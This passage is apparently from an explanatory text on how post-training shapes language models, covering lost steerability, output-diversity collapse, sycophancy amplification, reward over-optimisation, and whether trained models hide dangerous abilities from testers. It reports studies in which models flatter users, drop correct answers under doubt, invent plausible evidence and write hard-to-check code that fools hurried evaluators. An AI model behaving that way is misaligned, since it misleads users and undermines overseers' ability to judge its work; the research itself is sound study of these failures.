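Dierking and colleagues asked whether a model that ignores an instruction cannot tell which answer fits or can tell but does not comply. They favour the first explanation because, on most questions where steering failed, the model had also failed to recognise the fitting answer. Recognition training gave further support, because it restored the model's ability to adopt a view without training it to do so, and mostly left the trained default unchanged.

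However, the low recognition score may reflect a bias towards the trained answer rather than an inability to tell the answers apart. A question counts as recognised only if the model matches both descriptions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the trained answer would score zero. The score of 11% suggests that the models often chose the trained answer whatever the question was.

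The models' written answers support the same conclusion. An AI judge rated how well the models argued for a requested side, from 1 (the opposite side) to 7 (full agreement), with 4 as neutral. When Llama 3.1 was asked to argue against its training, its score fell from 6.28 to 4.89 near the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the final models scored 5.12. The final models still leaned towards the requested side in their own words, even though they almost never picked that side's answer from a list. After recognition training, the average for both sides rose to 6.63, though 13% of the answers were malformed.

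A second dataset fits the recognition account less well. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority views of opposing groups in Pew Research Center surveys. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%. The team acknowledges that this training may have helped partly because its prompts closely resembled the steering prompts. They also ran each experiment only once.

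These results rule out the view that post-training changes only a model's default behaviour and that a clear request will always recover its other abilities. They are weaker evidence that training erased any knowledge. The written answers and the recovery on unfamiliar topics suggest that much of it remained. But an ability that no request can recover is lost in practice to a user, who can only send requests. A developer can retrain the model and may be able to restore the ability without undoing the default.

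The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. Dierking and colleagues propose a training objective with a second penalty, which grows as the model's mix of views moves away from the mix the developer chose. In two preliminary tests, this objective kept the model's default mix closer to the chosen one, but they have not shown that it protects steerability.

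### Do trained models hide abilities that base models show?

Developers test models for dangerous skills before releasing them, so it matters for safety whether post-training hides abilities. Some researchers argue that testing only the finished model could miss such skills. They compare the finished model to a chess program whose trainers reward close games and penalise wins. Its results would look mediocre, but it would need to play very well to keep every game close. On this view, developers should test the base model too.

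Others reply that developers do not train in this way. Companies want their models to be good at programming, mathematics and long tasks, so post-training rewards these skills, and base models usually do worse at them. The base version of GPT-4 performed poorly when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave it such tasks. A test of the base model could therefore underestimate a skill even more than a test of the finished model.

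Much of the disagreement depends on which ability is being tested and how many attempts the test allows. For an ability that training rewards, it is better to test the finished model if the test allows only one attempt. A base model may still solve more problems over hundreds of attempts, as Yue and colleagues found on problems with checkable answers. For skills that training discourages, such as help with biological weapons or cybercrime, both camps expect the finished model to show less than it can do. Critics of base-model testing recommend testing a version trained to be as helpful as possible, without safety restrictions, or using a small amount of extra training on the skill.

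Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that extra training works better than cleverer prompts, since retraining succeeded on their multiple-choice questions where explicit instructions failed almost completely. But their recognition training also supplied the correct match between answers and values, so some of the recovery could have been new learning. A tester can check by giving the same training to a model that never had the skill and comparing how fast the two improve.

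## Why do the model's answers become so similar?

Post-training makes a model's answers to the same request more alike. Five people who ask a post-trained chatbot for a joke about coffee may all get the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged, whereas a base model's jokes vary more. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse, the mode being the most common value in a set. It is less serious than the loss of steerability in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, because the model can often still give a different answer when a user asks for one.

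### Evidence from human comparisons

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects the variety of a model's answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Before and after RLHF, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF improved the summaries, according to GPT-4, but made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning. It did not clearly change how often they contradicted one another.

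Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model had settled into one style. The reward model's scoring does not fully explain this. Kirk and colleagues used the reward model without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model. On measures of wording and meaning, the chosen summaries of different posts were about as varied as that model's ordinary ones, or more so.

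The team saw no meaningful difference in variety in models that followed general instructions. They suspect the measures are at fault, because these suit texts about a sentence long. Answers to instructions are longer, and RLHF tends to lengthen them further, which distorts the scores. Their evidence that human feedback reduces variety is therefore good for summaries but inconclusive for general chat.

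### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through every stage of its training, using copies its developers released after each stage. The researchers compared 13 copies, each with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values.

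The copies belong to three lines. Think models reason at length before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. To measure variety in meaning, the team turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then averaged the distances between pairs of answers. The table shows how each stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks:

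| Line | Imitation (SFT) | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety while imitating examples, before any training on preference pairs. Its 2.3 million examples came from just two teacher models. Instruct also learned from several GPT models, and it kept more variety until DPO. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in Instruct and 4% in Think, mainly because Think had little variety left.

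Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which a model loses variety depends on the training data as well as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's imitation stage started from the already collapsed Think model. Instruct then regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, which suggests that examples from more sources can partly reverse a collapse. But the Think and Instruct lines ended with almost the same variety, so broader data delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

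These results are weaker evidence about human feedback than Kirk and colleagues' are. GPT models judged some of the preference pairs, the study names no human raters, and the reinforcement learning used checkable rewards. RL-Zero's models may also have scored high on variety because training hardly improved them. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems on a single attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, while Think solved 93%.

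Stories show the trade-off between variety and quality most clearly. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt had a Vendi score of about 6.9, meaning they were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. The finished Think and Instruct models scored only about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were almost as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only about half the time.

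The repetition is easy to miss because the model tells much the same story in different words. In Think's stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Individual stories are better than before, but the same few patterns recur across all 16.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives?

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a model attempts the same sum 16 times, gets it right eight times and makes a different mistake each of the other eight, its answers vary widely. Training that removes the mistakes makes the answers more alike without taking away anything useful.

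To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones. The share of the overall loss that remained among correct answers was 83% on a test of following precise formatting instructions, 57–64% in mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, it was under 10%, so nearly all the lost variety there had come from wrong programs.

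The narrowing among correct answers can be small in absolute terms. On GSM8K, where there were few ways to solve the problems, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, and those of Think and Instruct scored between 1.3 and 1.6.

Even so, the similarity limits what a user gains from asking again. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. With 16 answers per question on GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly always the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer tended to be the misconception.

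This split doesn't work for stories or opinions, which have no answer key. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, Think's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. The lost answers may have included both incoherent ones and reasonable minority views. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can detect a narrower range of answers but can't identify which perspectives are missing.

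### The objective concentrates probability on a few answers

The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty predicts much of this narrowing. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two answers, A and B, at that optimum:

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(A)}{p_{\text{start}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

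The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with their reward gap divided by β, so a small β magnifies small gaps. If A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is higher by 0.1, the reward model predicts that people would choose A in 52.5% of comparisons, which makes the two answers almost equally good. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. At β = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000, and at 0.001, which developers do use, it exceeds 10⁴³. The model then gives only A, even if the reward gap is only noise in the reward model.

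When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, whatever the value of β. Checkable rewards are usually 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any other, so all correct answers are rewarded equally. If one correct method starts out 15 times as likely as another, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, even though training makes wrong answers less likely.

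In practice, training can narrow the answers further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, so the training process probably contributed to the narrowing. Rewarding the model for answering 1 makes it less likely to answer 2, as in Zhu and colleagues' training on correct answers alone, so a lead can grow until the model no longer gives the other number.

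Kirk and colleagues' experiments give another reason not to rely on the optimum alone. According to the formula, a larger β should preserve more of the starting model's variety. But when they raised β, summaries of the same post became more alike. The summaries also got worse, as expected.

The exponential also affects people who disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of raters prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, which gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4). If the starting model gives both kinds equally often, the ratio at the optimum is

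$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1 this ratio is 1.5, so the model gives blunt advice 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1 it is about 58, and 98% of users get blunt advice. Xiao and colleagues (2024), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, called this takeover by the majority "preference collapse". Dierking and colleagues saw a weaker version of it even when preferences were almost evenly split. A perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the reward gap already reflects the raters' choices correctly.

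### Raters prefer familiar text

The raters' taste may narrow the answers further. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people favour typical text, meaning text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they see often and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. If raters bring these habits to their comparisons, the reward model learns them.

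Zhang and colleagues express this as a reward with two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{start}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The starting model's probability serves as the measure of typicality, because pre-training teaches a model which text is common. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

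$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The starting probability now has an exponent greater than 1, so the model gives likely answers more often and unlikely ones less often, even when all are equally good.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated the correctness and helpfulness of answers separately. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same mark for correctness, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from a Llama base model and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base.

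Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and starts by telling them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 5.7, or 6.7. Raising each probability to that power and rescaling gives the following:

| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Chance that two users hear the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
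| Optimum at β = 1 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 44% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | 93% |

A joke can still overcome the bias, but it has to be much better. Without any preference for typical text, the third joke would become as likely as the first at β = 0.1 if its reward were higher by 0.1 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.09. With the preference, its true quality has to be higher by (0.57 + 0.1) × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.61. Unbiased raters would prefer a joke that much better 65% of the time.

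The exponent of 6.7 is illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The word "bias" is also questionable, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the more typical one may sometimes deserve its higher mark.

The pattern also appears in other data. In *Verbalized Sampling*, base models with no preference training gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in roughly 52–62% of pairs across four preference datasets. This is only a little above chance, and in one of the datasets the judgements came from GPT-4 rather than people. The evidence that raters reward typical text is fairly good, but it is less certain how much of the collapse this preference explains, especially as Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety before any preferences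 were used in its training.

### The same names and the same numbers

Repetition is easy to count in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. Names such as Elara and Elias recurred often. When the models wrote without special instructions, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the names had been drawn evenly from a list of only 14.

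When given a list of names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead. They also began to invent names, which more than halved the share that appear in civil registers. A ban penalises particular words, and as with penalties in training, the probability moves to the model's next most likely choices.

Models also repeat plots. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an estimate that plots vary seven to nine times as much in human stories as in models' stories. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In that case, the training examples explain the repetition more directly than raters' taste does.

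Asking for a random choice is an even simpler test, since no answer is better than another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the trials. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of trials, and when asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of the trials. Five other model families also favoured certain answers, though mostly different ones.

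Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their trained versions. They specified a set of probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B, asked for one choice at a time, and measured how much of the probability the models misallocated. After training, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so human feedback can't be the only cause.

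In OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage:

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 0.41 |
| After training on checkable rewards | 0.44 |

More training does not have this effect in general. A version of Qwen2.5 that was further pre-trained on text without instructions, much of it code, had an error of 0.17, slightly below its base model's 0.20.

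The main finding of West and Potts (2025) is the title of their paper, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that aligned models of many families and sizes produce very similar outputs, so switching to another chatbot may not add much variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

A user can recover some of the variety by changing the request. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The most likely reply is then a set of different jokes rather than one particular joke, and the team argues that this set resembles the range the model learned in pre-training. They report that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

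The numbers in *Verbalized Sampling* make it possible to check how much the probabilities add to a plain list. The table gives average scores for variety of meaning, where 100 is the maximum, followed by human ratings of variety from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 1.90 | 18.3 / 2.07 | 21.9 / 2.39 |
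| Stories | 22.2 / 2.74 | 29.6 / 2.76 | 34.7 / 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 1.83 | 58.8 / 2.93 | 62.5 / 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone produced about nine-tenths of the gain by either measure. For stories, it produced more than half of the gain in the automatic score, but people noticed almost no difference until probabilities were added. A separate test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) favours the plain list. On simple questions with many right answers, verbalized sampling with Llama 8B covered slightly more of the answers than asking for all of them did. With GPT-4o it covered somewhat fewer, reaching 87% after 100 answers, compared with 93% without probabilities.

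A list probably helps because the model can see the jokes it has already written and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. Mozo Quesada and colleagues kept a similar record of names across a whole collection of stories. Their program has the model write each story with blanks for the names, asks it for several sets of names with probabilities, and favours sets whose names have seldom been used before. Sampling the sets by their stated probabilities cut repetition by 89% on average. Also favouring seldom-used names brought the reduction to 95%, and the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

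Verbalized sampling has little effect on accuracy. On factual questions, the top answer was correct 33% of the time with the method and 31% without it. Writing five answers takes more computing than writing one, and smaller models gained less variety and sometimes wrote worse answers.

Jang and colleagues offer further evidence that the variety remains in the model. They asked GPT-4o to answer opinion questions in the role of various Americans, and 57% of the combinations of role and question produced the same answer in all 50 repetitions. When they asked it to estimate what share of the public would give each answer, the error against real surveys fell from 0.46 to 0.22. This is better evidence than their tests with stated probabilities, where the model only had to repeat figures from the prompt.

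Karouzos and colleagues are less hopeful about such methods. They conclude that changes at inference, when a finished model writes its answers, are not enough to repair the loss. However, they tested only one such change, stopping Think from reasoning before it answered, and did not try asking for several answers at once. Stopping the reasoning left the variety of answers as low as before on almost every task and reduced accuracy on the harder tasks.

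The two groups' results are compatible. Asking for five jokes doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next plain request will still produce the usual joke. Users who know to ask for several answers can get much of the variety back, but most people send plain requests, and changing the replies they get requires different training.

### Changing the reward or the examples

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward. Among answers that score above a chosen threshold, the rarer ones receive a bonus. If $z$ is the most likely of the good answers, every good answer $y$ gets the reward

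$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{start}}(z) - \log p_{\text{start}}(y)\big).$$

In the earlier example of three jokes, with β at 0.1, the second joke receives a bonus of 0.05 and the third a bonus of 0.09. These bonuses cancel the two jokes' lower starting probabilities, so at the optimum the model tells each of the three jokes a third of the time.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often in many runs with this reward. The results of a test on open-ended chat were less clear. The better of two versions gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 under GRPO, and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But its answers varied no more in meaning than those under GRPO (0.193 for both), and less than the untrained model's (0.220). The bonus also doesn't correct the raters. If the reward model gives a lower score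 to an unusual answer, that answer may never reach the threshold.

Other methods change which answers training favours. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that selects rare, high-quality answers for preference data, another that gives unique answers more weight, and a third that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. These methods address the cause more directly than a prompt does, but someone still has to decide when an unusual answer is good, since a rare plot may be welcome in a story but a rare dose in medical advice is probably a mistake.

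The examples that a model imitates also affect how varied its answers are. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to use more than one or two teacher models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, go further and argue that collapse can be avoided. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, as in the last column of the table of jokes, and compare the model's result with that of the people whose answers it is supposed to reproduce.

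Researchers trained four small models that had already learned to follow instructions on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of them had typical coincidence rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough human answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and training brought both groups closer to the human level.

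A theorem accounts for this. If $C(p)$ is the chance of a coincidence among people and $C(q)$ the chance for the model, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

Imitation training reduces the KL divergence on the right. Once the divergence falls to 0.01, the two rates can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that imitates a varied population closely enough must also give varied answers.

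In the experiment, a model regained variety after post-training, but through supervised fine-tuning on human answers, not RLHF. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data does not remove the causes rooted in preferences. In RLHF, better training brings the model closer to the optimum for its reward, and with a small β that optimum may still be to tell one joke 97% of the time.

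## What happens when people prefer the worse answer?

RLHF trains a model towards whatever raters choose, and raters make mistakes. If they overlook an error, they may choose the answer containing it, and training then makes similar answers more likely. If they choose an answer for a poor reason, such as its length, training reinforces that feature too. The exponential turns a slight preference for a worse answer into a near-certainty, just as it does with a slight preference for one joke over another.

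Researchers have studied this most closely in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes the answer less accurate or the judgement less sound. A sycophantic model may accept a false claim, drop a correct answer when the user doubts it, or praise a poor essay because the user wrote it.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a behaviour more common. It does so when, among the starting model's answers, the behaviour tends to go with a higher reward. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, let $s$ be the share of the starting model's answers that show it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the share changes by

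$$\frac{s(1-s)(m_1 - m_0)}{s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model endorses it 30% of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.2 higher than every correction. Only differences in score matter, so we can score corrections at 0, which makes $m_0$ equal to 1. With β at 0.2, $m_1$ is $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or 2.72. The share of endorsements rises by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 0.24, to 54%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means raters pick the endorsement in only 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the same slight preference raises the share of endorsements to 76%, and with β at 0.02 the model almost never corrects the user.

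The factor $s(1-s)$ is small when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If the starting model endorsed the belief 1% of the time, the same bias at β = 0.2 would raise the rate to only 2.7%. Sycophancy can therefore increase most on questions where the starting model's answers are mixed.

The average reward reliably determines whether endorsements or corrections become more common only when β is large. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring answers count for more. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and an excellent 5% score 3. Corrections then average only 0.15, and at β = 1 endorsements rise from 30% to 37%. At β = 0.5 the few excellent corrections outweigh the higher average of endorsements, which fall to 13%. Likewise, a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can make endorsements more common even when corrections score higher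 on average.

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices, endorsements get the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the endorsement, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. The reward can therefore favour corrections even when most raters prefer the endorsement in most pairs. For example, if raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth because that endorsement is outrageous, the average is −0.11.

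Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because they seem kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that comparisons collected this way produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this conjecture.

They also derive a correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

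$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the first example λ is 0.2, which cancels the gap and returns the rate to 30%. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected one stays closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, so it keeps as much as possible of what it learned from the feedback. The correction doesn't remove the original 30%. It also needs a program that detects when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them, and the model could learn to exploit that program's errors during training. Shapira and colleagues have not tried the correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

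Their experiments test the first half of the theory. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a doubt, and had a model write 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each. Public reward models gave endorsements the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of change, although choosing among finished answers is simpler than training. On most of these prompts, selecting for higher reward therefore made the answers more truthful.

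### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

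To look for a cause, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. An effect of that size can still matter, because a 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24, slightly more than the gap that raised endorsements from 30% to 54% in the example.

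In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the misconception to answers that corrected it. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeable answers, because they were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had no internet access and were judging answers to somebody else's message, though some may have shared the misconception.

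The effect on trained models was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and demonstrations probably contribute.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* makes a further distinction, because agreeing with a user who is right is simply good service. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human comparisons, and also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

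| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where agreeing is correct. The 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, is the worrying figure. It fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. But the collections also differ in their users, topics and instructions, and the paper did not train any models on them. The evidence suggests that some groups of raters reward flattery on some kinds of question, but that human raters don't prefer it in general.

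### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can also choose a worse answer because they can't tell that it is worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more common. They had models answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and write programs for difficult problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so they could measure how often people's judgements were wrong.

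The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The results of these tests matched people's verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched one another.

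Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program, with a bonus for being right. The table gives their error rates, in per cent, before and after the model's training. "Wrong answers accepted" is the share of wrong answers that people judged correct, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
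|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. On programming tasks, they spent slightly more time on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

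Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent and it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

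When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in the reward. The experiment used small models and hurried evaluators. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The experiment shows what can happen when raters have too little time for the task, as is common in commercial feedback, but it doesn't show that careful readers would be fooled as often.

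### Length and presentation

Length is the easiest quality to reward by mistake. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters have some reason to like them, and a reward model can learn to favour length itself. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a reward model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website led a model to write longer but worse answers. One of the AI agents in the RSI Arena experiment decided that length was the main way to win votes.

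Removing the reward for length does not stop quality from falling when training goes too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods with and without a correction for length. The correction changed how win rates varied with distance from the starting model, but it did not prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones did.

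Answers can also look expert without being right. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on an automatic reward that was a poor guide to accuracy. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its answers to 141 of 320 test questions changed from right to wrong, and only four changed from wrong to right. No human raters took part, but the result shows that rewarding the appearance of expertise can make a model much less accurate. A reward based on human ratings can have the same flaw, because raters like familiar text and a confident tone.

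### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it adds its own errors to those of the raters. Training then steers the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. At first the reward model's score and real quality rise together, but with further training the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

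Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in the InstructGPT setting. Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained language models on the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the large one.

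Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. True quality, measured from the starting point, followed the curve

$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

under reinforcement learning, and $d\,(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-N sampling. Here $a$ describes the early gains, and $b$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Both depend on the method. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks when $\log d = a/b - 1$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, for example, the peak comes at $d = 2.7$, with a gain of about 1.4. By $d = 7.4$ the whole gain has disappeared, although the score that the model trains on may still be rising.

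Random errors in the reward model are not enough to cause this fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally. Picking high scorers then selects for both quality and noise, so on average half of any gain in the score is real, and stricter selection still improves quality. The downturn that Gao and colleagues observed requires another kind of error, such as a reward model that misjudges unusual answers which training makes common.

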